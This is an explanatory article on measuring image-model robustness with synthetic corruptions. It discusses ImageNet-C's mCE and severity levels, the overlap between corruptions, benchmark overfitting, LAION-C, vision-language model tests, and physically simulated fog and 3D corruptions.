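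Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. It makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but loses slightly more accuracy when images are corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks, and that most of the improvement came from better overall accuracy. The mCE can also improve without any gain on clean images. A ResNet-50 trained with two special methods has an mCE of 53.6% on the benchmark's leaderboard, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Its clean error is 24.2%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 23.9%.

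Dividing by AlexNet's errors also gives the corruptions unequal weights. AlexNet gets 56.5% of the brightened images wrong and 92.3% of those with impulse noise. A model that cuts its error by 10 points therefore lowers its corruption error by almost 18 points on brightness but only 11 on impulse noise. The relative version can be even more uneven, because some of AlexNet's accuracy drops are small. SqueezeNet, a compact network, scores 229% on JPEG compression, where it loses about 39 points of accuracy and AlexNet loses 17. Without that corruption, its relative mCE would fall from 118% to 110%. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that any baseline will do, even an error of 100%, which turns the score into a plain average. Publishing the plain error rates alongside the mCE requires no extra testing and lets readers apply their own weights.

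### Small differences in the software

Two teams can both use ImageNet-C and still test different images. The benchmark's official instructions strongly recommend the released JPEG files over corruptions computed on the fly, so that everyone tests the same images. But anyone who wants to corrupt their own photographs has to run the code, which exists in several versions. YAMLE, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, contains an adaptation that accepts images of any size and produces motion blur by a different method. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has a rebuilt copy of the dataset, whose release notes for version 3.1.0 list fixes to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding.

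Whether an image is resized before or after it is corrupted affects how severe the corruption is. If software adds noise to a picture and then halves its width and height, each new pixel is the average of four old ones, which halves the noise. This reduces severity 3 of the benchmark's Gaussian noise to roughly severity 1. The effect of blur also depends on image size, since a 3-pixel disc that ruins a thumbnail is hardly visible in a 12-megapixel photograph.

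One remedy is to set a corruption's strength relative to the objects in the picture. *CrowdCC* (Hasan and Peng, 2026), a benchmark for crowd-counting software, does this for six corruptions. Its strongest camera shake is a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring heads, or about 4 pixels in one dataset and 9 in another.

The files in ImageNet-C are lightly compressed after the corruption, so the noisy images also contain slight JPEG damage. With stronger effects, the order can greatly change the resulting image, since blur smooths away noise only if it is applied after the noise.

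Giving all 15 corruptions equal weight in the average is also a choice. When Hendrycks and Dietterich applied a noise-removal filter to the images before ResNet-50 classified them, the mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They suspect that the filter erased fine detail from images with other corruptions, which outweighed its benefit on noise. The average suits someone who expects all 15 corruptions equally often, but the noise results are more relevant to someone whose camera mostly suffers from noise.

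### What a severity number stands for

Severity 3 sounds like a measurement, but it is only the third setting in a list that a programmer wrote. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker and colleagues measured what each setting does. They applied the ImageNet-C corruptions and two other collections to photographs from COCO, a standard object-detection dataset, and compared each corrupted picture with its original in three ways:

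- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures the average squared difference between pixels, in decibels. A lower figure means more distortion, and every 10 decibels is a factor of ten.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. A score of 1 means the pictures are identical.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two pictures. A higher figure means a bigger difference.

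| Corruption | PSNR, severity 1 | PSNR, severity 3 | PSNR, severity 5 | LPIPS, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 0.29 |
| Defocus blur | 24.6 | 22.2 | 20.7 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 | 0.51 |
| Fog | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11.8 | 0.31 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 0.39 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4 | 18.7 | 18.2 | 0.21 |

At severity 3, frost is 17 decibels worse than JPEG compression, which means its squared error is about 50 times as large. Even the mildest frost changes the pixels more than the strongest JPEG compression does. The severity levels are not always in order of strength. Elastic distortion is stronger at severities 1 and 2 than at 5, so accuracy could rise with the severity number for reasons unrelated to the model.

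Corruptions with the same name can also be different operations. Becker and colleagues compared Gaussian blur in ImageNet-C and in ARNIQA, a project on judging image quality. ImageNet-C's severity 1 (27.5 decibels) is about as strong as ARNIQA's severity 3 (27.4), while ARNIQA's severity 1 has no measurable effect. Five of ARNIQA's 24 operations, including its colour shift, left the COCO images practically unchanged at all five levels, so a detector tested on them would look perfectly robust. Measuring the difference between the input and output images takes little compute and can catch this problem before any models are run.

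These measures do not show how hard an image is to recognise. By PSNR, severity-3 brightening (12.9 decibels) is a bigger change than severity-3 noise (15.8), but AlexNet misclassifies far more of the noisy images. The measures also rank corruptions differently. At severity 3, frost is stronger than Gaussian noise by PSNR and SSIM but weaker by LPIPS. Becker and colleagues therefore use the measures to describe severity levels, not to predict errors, and leave the original levels unchanged.

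The measurements still let readers compare benchmarks. The strongest Gaussian noise in *CrowdCC* is labelled "High", but its σ of 0.05 (about 26 decibels) makes it milder than severity 1 in ImageNet-C.

All three measures need the clean original, which a natural photograph of fog does not have. An evaluator therefore cannot use them to determine which severity matches real fog.

### Matching synthetic weather to real weather

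Hasan and Peng found a partial way around this for rain and snow. They compared photographs labelled as rainy or snowy in an existing crowd dataset with clear ones, looking for simple appearance statistics that differed. They kept contrast and colour saturation for rain, and brightness and saturation for snow. They then required each severity of their synthetic rain and snow to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs on those statistics. The photographs don't need clean counterparts, because the comparison is between groups of images.

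The check rules out weather that is far too grey, too bright or too colourful, but it is much weaker evidence that the rain looks realistic. Someone could make a sunny photograph pass by turning down its contrast and saturation, without adding any rain. The statistics also don't measure the shape of the streaks, how they vary with distance, or whether they hide the heads that the software has to count. The benchmark's haze, low light and other corruptions have no such comparison with real photographs.

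Hasan and Peng state that their check does not test whether the ranking of models carries over to natural weather. This matters because, among 26 models, the one with the lowest error on clean images was also the best on corrupted images in only one of four datasets. If synthetic rain can change the preferred model, the difference between synthetic and real rain might change it too. Hasan and Peng also did not test combinations of corruptions, such as low light with motion blur and compression, although a phone picture taken at night often has all three.

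### Whether the label still fits

Synthetic corruption saves money only if the original label still fits the corrupted image. In image classification it usually does, since a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog. Synthetic corruption also produces exact pairs of clean and corrupted images, which natural collections rarely have, so an evaluator can see which answers changed. *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses such pairs to test whether editing a network's internal representations of corrupted images recovers the accuracy it had on the clean ones.

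Labels that record positions are easier to invalidate. Elastic distortion moves parts of the picture, but the usual detection benchmarks do not move the boxes around objects to match. Becker and colleagues warn that some of the measured drop in performance then comes from misplaced boxes. In *CrowdCC*, 16 of the 23 corruptions leave every labelled head in place, and the other seven crop, warp or cover some of them. Hasan and Peng delete the labels of the missing heads and scale the counting error to the share that remains. The typical loss is 9.4% of heads, but at the extreme a narrower field of view removes 80%. Without the correction, a model that counted the visible people perfectly would still score badly.

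A strong enough corruption can invalidate a label even if every object stays in place. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severity levels as running from "negligible to pulverizing". At the top of that range, the labelled object can be impossible to see, which is why some evaluators leave out severity 5. They also leave it out because nearly all models fail on very hard images, which makes the models difficult to compare. AlexNet's average error on impulse noise is 92.3%, so a worse model's error could be at most 7.7 percentage points higher.

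Scores calculated with and without severity 5 are not comparable. Suppose that in the earlier fog example the model's errors at severities 1 to 5 were 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and AlexNet's were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Dropping severity 5 would lower the same model's corruption error from 57% to 54%.

There is also a good argument for keeping severity 5, because cameras are sometimes used in conditions where nothing is recognisable, and a system that should then slow down or ask for help needs testing in those conditions. For measuring ordinary accuracy, showing people a sample of images from every corruption and severity and excluding the combinations they cannot recognise is better than dropping a whole level. Images with severity 5 JPEG compression may well be recognisable when those with severity 4 impulse noise are not. Hasan and Peng similarly reviewed corrupted training images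 when setting their severity levels, to make sure that the labelled heads were still visible.

### Testing vision-language models

By 2026 researchers were applying the same method to models that answer questions about pictures. For *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) assembled 49 image changes, 42 with three strengths and seven that are either on or off, making 133 settings. They tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the results do not cover the strongest commercial systems. The questions came from MMBench, which mostly tests what a model can see, and MMMU-Pro, which tests university-level reasoning. Although they used only a fifth of each question set, each model had to answer about 189,000 questions.

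The main results cover nine of the models. The largest losses on MMBench came from enlarging the image sixfold, which lowered accuracy by 26 to 34 points, and from strong elastic distortion. The strongest JPEG compression reduced the accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point. Enlarging a picture should not remove anything from it, so the damage presumably happens afterwards, when software resizes or cuts the picture to fit the model. If so, the fault lies as much in the image pipeline as in the model's vision, and the pipeline would be much cheaper for a developer to fix.

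Saxena and colleagues calculate an mCE with a newer reference model in place of AlexNet, and report each model's worst accuracy drop beside it. Five of the nine models show why both are useful:

| Model | Accuracy on clean MMBench images | mCE | Largest accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 62.9% | 29.4 points |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 77.5% | 26.3 points |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 78.2% | 33.9 points |
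| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 92.0% | 29.4 points |
| Gemma-3-12B (reference) | 85.3% | 100% | 32.1 points |

The mCE adds little information here beyond the clean accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B's mCE is almost exactly 63%, the ratio of its error rate on clean questions (9.3%) to Gemma's (14.7%). Most of the 133 settings do little harm, so averaging over them mostly repeats the clean result. The worst case separates Qwen3-VL-4B from Molmo2-8B, which have the same clean accuracy and nearly the same mCE. But it depends on a single setting, so an evaluator can make it as bad as they like by adding a harsher one.

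Saxena and colleagues also found that stronger corruption often did not mean lower accuracy. Mild glass blur, which scrambles neighbouring pixels and smooths them, lowered accuracy on MMBench by an average of 8.1 points, more than most other corruptions did at full strength. Glass blur did less harm at higher strengths. Across all corruptions, a higher strength caused a smaller drop than a lower one in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro.

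These percentages probably overstate the effect. A difference of one question counts as a violation, and many of the drops are tiny. Saxena and colleagues argue that chance plays no part because they fixed the random settings of each corruption, but a different sample of questions could still reverse a small difference. On MMMU-Pro, the models also lose only 12 points on average when they get no image at all, which leaves little room for a corruption to lower their scores. The glass blur result is too large and consistent to explain this way. It may be partly due to the corruption itself, since Becker and colleagues found that the ImageNet-C version of glass blur is also out of order, with severity 2 slightly milder than severity 1 by PSNR.

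Some of the simplest changes caused large drops on MMBench: 10.3 points for turning the picture upside down, 10.1 for inverting its colours and 6.9 for mirroring it. Saxena and colleagues take this as evidence that the models depend on normal orientation and colour. However, they kept the questions and answers the same. Inverting the colours turns a red car cyan, and mirroring moves a cup from the left of a plate to the right, so a model that describes the new picture correctly can be marked wrong. The questions whose answers changed need to be removed before these drops are treated as a weakness in the models.

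## Choosing which corruptions to include

After removing the corruptions that invalidate the labels, an evaluator still has to choose among the rest. Suppose a benchmark averages ten corruptions: eight kinds of noise, one blur and one fog. If a new model's error rate is 20 points lower on each kind of noise but 20 points higher on both blur and fog, its average error falls by 12 points, even though it is a worse choice for foggy roads.

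ImageNet-C may be a milder case, since three of its 15 corruptions are noises and four are blurs. Whether that is too many depends on how far a model's success on one of them carries over to the others, which nobody can judge from the images alone.

### Measuring how much two corruptions overlap

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure how much two corruptions overlap by training networks on them. If training on noise also makes a network better at handling blur, and training on blur helps with noise, the two corruptions partly test the same ability.

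The method needs three untrained copies of one network. The first copy, s, trains on clean images only. The second, m₁, trains on a mixture of clean images and images with corruption c₁, and the third, m₂, does the same with corruption c₂. All three then label a clean test set and two corrupted versions of it. The robustness score R(m, c) is the accuracy of network m on images with corruption c, divided by its accuracy on clean images. The overlapping score is

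O(c₁, c₂) = max{0, (a + b) / 2}

where

a = [R(m₁, c₂) − R(s, c₂)] / [R(m₂, c₂) − R(s, c₂)]

b = [R(m₂, c₁) − R(s, c₁)] / [R(m₁, c₁) − R(s, c₁)]

The first fraction, a, is the benefit that training on c₁ brings on c₂, as a share of the benefit from training on c₂ itself. The second, b, is the same thing in the other direction. Here is an example with invented accuracies:

| Network | Clean images | Noisy images | Blurred images |
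|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clean images only | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| Trained with noise | 80% | 72% | 56% |
| Trained with blur | 80% | 48% | 72% |

Clean accuracy is the same throughout, so we can use the percentages in place of the robustness scores. On blurred images, training on noise raises accuracy by 8 points and training on blur raises it by 24, so a is 8/24, or 0.33. On noisy images, training on blur raises accuracy by 8 points and training on noise raises it by 32, so b is 8/32, or 0.25. The overlapping score is the average of a and b, 0.29. A corruption scores 1 with itself, and two corruptions score 0 if training on either one doesn't improve accuracy on the other.

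The formula has two weaknesses. If a corruption hardly harms the standard network, training on it gains almost nothing, so a denominator is close to zero and the score becomes unstable. The score can also be 0 even when training on c₁ helps with c₂, if training on c₂ does harm on c₁, because the maximum applies to the average of the two fractions.

Laugros and colleagues computed the scores for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet and two network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. This took thirty trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor. The two designs gave very similar scores. Noises, blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression all damage fine texture, and they overlapped substantially with each other.

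They then split the benchmark into two groups. The first holds the eight corruptions that contribute most to the overlap (the noises, the blurs and pixelation), and the second holds the other seven. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four versions of it that researchers had trained for robustness. Stylized-ImageNet repaints training photographs in the style of artworks, AugMix blends several simple alterations of each picture, ANT adds noise that a second network has learned to generate, and DeepAugment distorts a picture's representation inside a network. The table gives corruption errors, on which lower is better:

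| Training | First group (8) | Second group (7) | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | 73% | 53% | 63% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 71% | 68% | 56% | 69% |
| AugMix | 66% | 65% | 50% | 63% |
| ANT | 60% | 68% | 58% | 71% |
| DeepAugment | 59% | 63% | 60% | 72% |

Every method helps more on the first group than on the second. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to ImageNet-C, because researchers developed methods that did well on that benchmark, where progress on noise and blur improves the score more than progress on brightness. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because the first group started with higher errors, and so had more room to improve, and because ANT trains on noise by design.

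How the corruptions are weighted can decide which method wins. ANT beats AugMix over all 15 corruptions (about 64% against 66%, where lower is better). AugMix is better on the second group, and would win overall if that group made up more than two-thirds of the average.

The corruptions in the last two columns, "border" and "obstruction", don't overlap at all with any ImageNet-C corruption. "Border" paints a uniform grey band around the edge of the image, and "obstruction" puts a grey square over part of it. Three of the four robust networks do worse than the ordinary one on both. A good ImageNet-C score doesn't show that a network can handle a finger over the lens, which is a common fault in real photographs.

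### Drawing corruptions from categories

Later in 2021 the same team turned the score into a method for building benchmarks, in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They began with 40 candidate corruptions. Comparing all 780 pairs took only 41 networks, because the number of networks grows with the number of corruptions rather than the number of pairs. They then clustered the candidates into six categories, grouping corruptions that overlap strongly. As a check, they measured the correlation between robustness to one corruption and robustness to another. It averaged 0.67 within a category and 0.10 between categories.

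These two figures show the effect of imbalance. If a benchmark has 13 noise corruptions and one from each of the other five categories, and every pair correlates at the mean value, the benchmark's average has a correlation of 0.79 with robustness to a new kind of noise, but only 0.20 with robustness to a new corruption from any other category. If the 18 corruptions are instead split evenly, with three from each category, the correlation is 0.42 for a new corruption from any of the six.

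The algorithm for drawing a benchmark is simple:

1. Choose n of the six categories.
2. Draw k corruptions at random from each, which gives a benchmark of n × k corruptions.
3. To study imbalance, replace some of them with corruptions from other categories. The standard deviation of the number per category measures how uneven the result is. Two from each of six categories gives 0, and a split of 5, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 gives about 1.5.

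The team's code is public in the bds-ailab repository *common_corruption_benchmark*, but the owner archived it in April 2026 and it depends on software versions from around 2020. Following its instructions generates 1,000 benchmarks for a given n and k, so that no result depends on a single lucky selection.

Laugros and colleagues tested the benchmarks on 21 models. For each benchmark, they correlated the models' robustness to it with their robustness to five natural-shift sets: ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The mean correlation was 0.668 for benchmarks with two categories and 0.748 for those with three corruptions from each of six categories. It was 0.740 for balanced benchmarks and 0.680 for unbalanced ones. They used these results to build their own benchmark, ImageNet-Syn2Nat.

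On ImageNet-V2, however, the new benchmarks had a lower correlation than both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P is a companion to ImageNet-C that tests whether a model's answers stay stable as a picture changes slightly from frame to frame.

### How much weight the correlations can bear

Twenty-one models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The standard method for a 95% confidence interval converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts back. For r = 0.75 and n = 21, z is 0.97 and the margin is 0.46, so the interval runs from about 0.47 to 0.89. Both 0.668 and 0.748 lie well inside it. Estimating a correlation of 0.75 to within about 0.1 would take nearly 80 models.

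The comparison between kinds of benchmark is more reliable than the interval suggests, because every benchmark used the same models and much of the chance variation cancels out. But drawing a thousand benchmarks only removes chance variation from the choice of corruptions, not from the choice of models, and a different 21 models might favour a different number of categories. The bds-ailab instructions also pair robust models with plain counterparts, and models that share a design are not fully independent evidence.

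Accuracy drops on two shifted test sets can correlate even if the shifts have nothing in common, because both drops are measured from the same ordinary accuracy. If models range from 60% to 80% in ordinary accuracy but all score 30% on both shifted sets, their drops have a correlation of 1.

None of the five natural sets was built around degraded photographs, which is their largest limitation for studying fog or blur. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021) uses a more relevant set, 1,000 photographs with real blur, and finds that results on synthetic corruptions correlate with results on it. Taori and colleagues tested far more models, 204 in total, and often found little or no transfer from synthetic to natural shifts.

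The argument about averages is therefore a stronger reason to cover several categories evenly than the gain from 0.668 to 0.748. But it holds only if the evaluator does not know which corruptions will be most common in the camera's images.

### How a fixed list wears out

A well-balanced list of corruptions can still lose its value once developers know what is on it. Developers often train models on altered copies of their pictures, which is called data augmentation. ImageNet-C's rules discourage augmenting with the test corruptions, but Mintun and colleagues showed that leaving those out is not enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, using one type of alteration for each network, and tested them on motion blur. Although none had trained on blur, the networks trained on shifted, sheared or rotated copies did much better than an ordinary network,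 while colour alterations brought no gain. The training procedure had overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, and the result looks much like motion blur.

To measure such resemblances, they describe each transformation t by what it does to the features that a network extracts:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

Here φ(x) is the output of the last hidden layer of a network trained without any special augmentation. The minimal sample distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

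d = min over a of ‖f(a) − f̄‖

where a runs over a large sample of the alterations that the method can produce, f̄ is the average of f over samples of the corruption, and ‖ ‖ is ordinary straight-line distance. If three sampled alterations lie 2.0, 1.5 and 0.3 away from a corruption, the distance is 0.3. The real calculation used 100,000 alterations.

Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum distance, which one close match in 100,000 is enough to make small, because networks learn well from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the noise's share of the mixture was almost zero. A distance between averages would have grown steadily as that share fell.

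One study trained a network with each of 512 augmentation methods, made from every subset of nine basic alterations, and calculated the distance between each method and each corruption. The closer a method was to a corruption, the fewer mistakes the network made on it, although brightness was an exception. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of CIFAR-10's 15 standard corruptions.

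If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. To test this, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from those in ImageNet-C, including sparkles, checkerboards and ripples of refracted light. They called this set ImageNet-C̄ and chose the severities so that both benchmarks were about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

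| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points |
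| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 points | 6.7 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

Every gain shrinks on the new set, but by very different amounts. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, loses seven-eighths of its benefit. It beats AutoAugment, which applies combinations of alterations found by an automatic search, by almost 6 points on ImageNet-C but trails it by about a point on the new set.

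Five models that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent decline on ImageNet-C̄, so the new set is not simply harder. Three did better, one did about a point worse, and one hardly changed. The shrinkage may be understated. The distance measure probably should have excluded one of the ten corruptions, blue noise sample, because it scatters dark pixels over the picture much as impulse noise scatters bright ones. Without that corruption and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% from ordinary training.

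The broader methods kept more of their gains, so some of the progress on ImageNet-C was real. Mintun and colleagues compare the augmentations to the training data in ordinary machine learning, and the corruptions to the test data. Fifteen corruptions make a tiny test set, and a developer who keeps adjusting a method against them will overfit. They propose holding back a set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. ImageNet-C's four tuning corruptions are too similar to the main 15 to serve this purpose.

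The held-out corruptions should look unlike anything in the published benchmark. The main corruptions should resemble the degradation the evaluator expects in real photographs as closely as possible, since Mintun and colleagues suggest that results on synthetic corruptions carry over to natural ones when the two are perceptually similar. They did not test this on real photographs, and sparkles and checkerboards look no more like fog than ImageNet-C's noises do.

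### Models that have already seen the corruptions

Training on web images can unintentionally make a list of corruptions less useful as a test, because the model may already have seen similar ones. *LAION-C* reports that searching LAION-400M, a dataset of hundreds of millions of web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up images that resembled them.

The team therefore designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of small pictures with matching colours. Another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and a third shifts segments and colour channels to imitate a digital glitch. The others cover it with geometric shapes, paste patches of other images over it, or lighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. The team applied each distortion at five strengths to 4,368 ImageNet pictures in 16 broad classes, such as dog and boat,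 which produced about 131,000 images.

To check that the distortions were unfamiliar, the team compared image sets by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of their features differ. ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, and the new set was about 70. The team also notes that 58 models performed much worse on the new images, but that is weaker evidence, since an image can be hard to recognize just because little of the object is left.

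A fine-tuning test showed that the distorted images still contained enough information to recognise most objects. The team fine-tuned a large web-trained model on 336,000 images with the same six distortions. Its average accuracy on the benchmark rose from 57% to 88%, and its accuracy on images with pasted patches rose from 25% to 67%. A developer could easily spoil the benchmark this way, because accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.2%, and would not have revealed the extra training.

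Nineteen people also took the test in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to view each picture. The best models matched or beat the best person on most of the distortions, though people did better on the strongest vertical lines. This is evidence against the suspicion that web-trained models do well only on images like those in their training data. The commercial models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were superseded long ago, and newer models may have been trained on the study's public images.

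Whether it matters that a corruption appeared in a model's training data depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher testing how a model handles the unexpected needs corruptions that were absent from that data. A company choosing a model for foggy roads can accept one trained on images of fog from the web. For that company, ImageNet-C's fog is more relevant than a mosaic, provided it resembles real fog closely enough.

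### A selection procedure

An evaluator who has to draw up a list can proceed as follows:

1. Write down the degradations that the camera will meet and roughly how often. If these are known, weight the corruptions to match. If not, weight the categories equally.
2. Collect more candidates than the test needs, including ones that ImageNet-C lacks, such as an obstructed lens. Remove any that break the labels or hardly affect any model.
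3. Group the candidates by overlapping score. If training dozens of networks costs too much, run twenty or more existing models on each candidate and group the corruptions on which the same models do well. These models should have similar ordinary accuracy, or the groups will mostly reflect which models are better in general.
4. Take the same number of corruptions from each group, two or three if the budget allows, so that the result does not depend on the quirks of one algorithm.
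5. Set aside several corruptions that look unlike the rest, and keep them from the developers until the final test.
6. Find out what augmentation and what web data each model trained on. If the question is how a model copes with the unfamiliar, add artificial distortions of the LAION-C kind and report their scores separately.
7. Fix the list before running the models under comparison, and publish a score for each group beside the average.

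## Simulated, rephotographed and AI-generated corruptions

ImageNet-C's blur and fog do not vary with distance. Evaluators who want more realistic images without waiting for bad weather can compute a degradation from the scene's three-dimensional shape, rephotograph labelled pictures with a real camera, or use an AI model to generate the bad weather.

| Method | What it makes more realistic | Labels that survive | Main cost | Typical failure |
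|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with depth | Fog, focus and motion blur that vary with distance | Nearly all, including outlines | A depth map for each picture | Errors in the depth map show up in the fog or blur |
| Rephotographing | Exposure, sensor noise, room light | Class labels, and outlines if the photographs line up with the originals | A studio and days of automatic shooting | A flat picture casts no shadows and does not move |
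| AI generation or editing | Snow cover, wet roads, night lighting | Usually the class, less reliably the outlines | Checking the images | The labelled object changes or disappears |

### Fog that thickens with distance

For Foggy Cityscapes, Sakaridis and colleagues used the standard optical model of daytime fog:

I = J·t + L(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is a pixel's brightness in the clear picture, I is its brightness in fog, and L is the brightness of the fog itself. The object is d metres from the camera, β sets the thickness of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.

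Suppose β is 0.02, L is 0.9, and two dark cars each have a brightness of 0.2. For the car 10 metres away, t = exp(−0.2) = 0.819, so its brightness in fog is 0.2 × 0.819 + 0.9 × 0.181 = 0.33. For the car 100 metres away, t = exp(−2) = 0.135, so its brightness is 0.2 × 0.135 + 0.9 × 0.865 = 0.81. If a grey wall with a brightness of 0.6 stands right behind each car, the contrast between car and wall falls from 0.4 to 0.33 for the near car and to 0.05 for the far one.

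Visibility, the distance at which t drops to 5%, is 2.996/β, or 150 metres here. Severity therefore has a physical unit, which ImageNet-C's levels lack.

Finding d is difficult. Cityscapes photographs come in pairs taken by two cameras side by side. Software can estimate depth from the differences between the two images, but the resulting depth maps have large holes and severe errors. Sakaridis and colleagues divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and fitted a flat surface to each patch with reliable depth. They assigned each remaining patch the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour.

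They compared this method with a cruder way of filling the holes by training a network on each kind of fog and testing it on their 101 real foggy photographs. The network's score for overlap with the hand-drawn regions was 37.8% after training on the better fog, 36.2% with the cruder fog and 34.9% with no fog training. With so few photographs, the 1.6-point gap between the two methods is weak evidence that the more careful one helps. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), detectors trained only on synthetic fog did slightly worse in real fog than one trained only on clear weather. The paper gives artefacts from depth estimation as one possible cause. These experiments used synthetic fog for training rather than testing, but a test set made the same way would contain the same artefacts.

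Even a complete depth map can give the wrong distances for simulating fog. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) points out that datasets usually give an object's distance from the image plane, while the fog formula needs its distance from the camera. For an object 45 degrees off to one side, the distance from the camera is 41% longer. The paper adds fog to computer-rendered streets, for which depth is exact. The fog looks more realistic than in Foggy Cityscapes, but no part of the image is photographed. The formula also assumes uniform fog and daylight, so it does not suit a street at night, where each lamp lights the fog around it.

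Evaluators no longer need two cameras to measure distances, because a neural network can estimate depth from a single picture. *Test-Time Training for Robust Text-Guided Open-Vocabulary Object Counting* (2026) applies the same formula to ordinary photographs, using distances from one such network, Depth Anything V2. GPT-4o and human checkers separated indoor from outdoor scenes so that no fog or rain would appear indoors.

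### Blur, light and rain from scene geometry

*3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to 20 corruptions. To imitate a camera focused on something close, the software splits the scene into layers by depth, blurs each layer according to its distance from the layer in focus, and recombines them. For camera shake, it turns the picture into a 3D point cloud, moves a virtual camera through it, fills the resulting gaps, and combines the views. Near objects then blur more than distant ones, as in real photographs.

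Some of the corruptions require a full 3D model of the scene, not just depth, because they add lamps and shadows or move the camera until, for example, a plant hides part of a fridge. The software can work out the new labels in such cases, but only if someone has scanned the scene and labelled the scan. Three of the 20 corruptions, all concerning noise or colour, use no 3D information.

The extra computing is minor. On one graphics processor, depth-based focus took 0.87 seconds for 128 small images, compared with 0.54 seconds for ordinary defocus blur. Kar and colleagues released about a million corrupted images made from 16,000 originals. They set the severity levels so that average structural similarity matched ImageNet-C's.

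Labelled real images were scarce, so they checked the realism of their focus effects by comparing them with those of Adobe After Effects, a commercial program. Across 200 images, one model's errors on the two versions correlated at 0.80, higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. In a similar test on 1,280 images, errors with estimated depth and with true depth correlated at 0.79. Both figures show that the same images tend to be difficult for one model in both versions, but not that different models would keep their ranking. Neither comparison includes a naturally corrupted photograph.

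Kar and colleagues applied their corruptions to ImageNet and found general trends similar to those on ImageNet-C, with some differences. For example, ANT outperforms AugMix on ImageNet-C but not on the 3D version.

Rain is harder to simulate than fog because it also changes the ground. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) adds puddles and reflections to falling rain, with adjustable settings for each. In its survey, real rain received the top realism score in 38.8% of ratings, compared with 14.6% for a synthetic version called CS-Rain. The paper also plots how well segmentation models perform at each rain intensity beside their performance on ACDC's real rainy images, which helps an evaluator choose an intensity about as difficult as real rain.

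Driving researchers still use simpler, algorithmic weather effects. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports a driving model's results on snow, rain and fog from nuScenes-C, a set of 27 corruptions of recorded drives. The model's average collision rate was 0.16 or 0.17 in each kind of weather, about twice the 0.08 in clear conditions.

### Photographing labelled pictures again

A camera can add real degradation to an image that already has a label. To build ImageNet-ES, Baek, Park and colleagues put a large screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps in a completely dark room (*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, 2024). They displayed 2,000 labelled pictures from 200 ImageNet classes and photographed each one repeatedly with the lamps on and off.

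They varied three camera settings: ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light), shutter speed and aperture. They photographed the 1,000 test pictures at three values of each setting (27 combinations) and the 1,000 validation pictures at four (64 combinations). They also took five shots of every picture on automatic exposure. Repeating all of this under each lighting condition produced 202,000 photographs.

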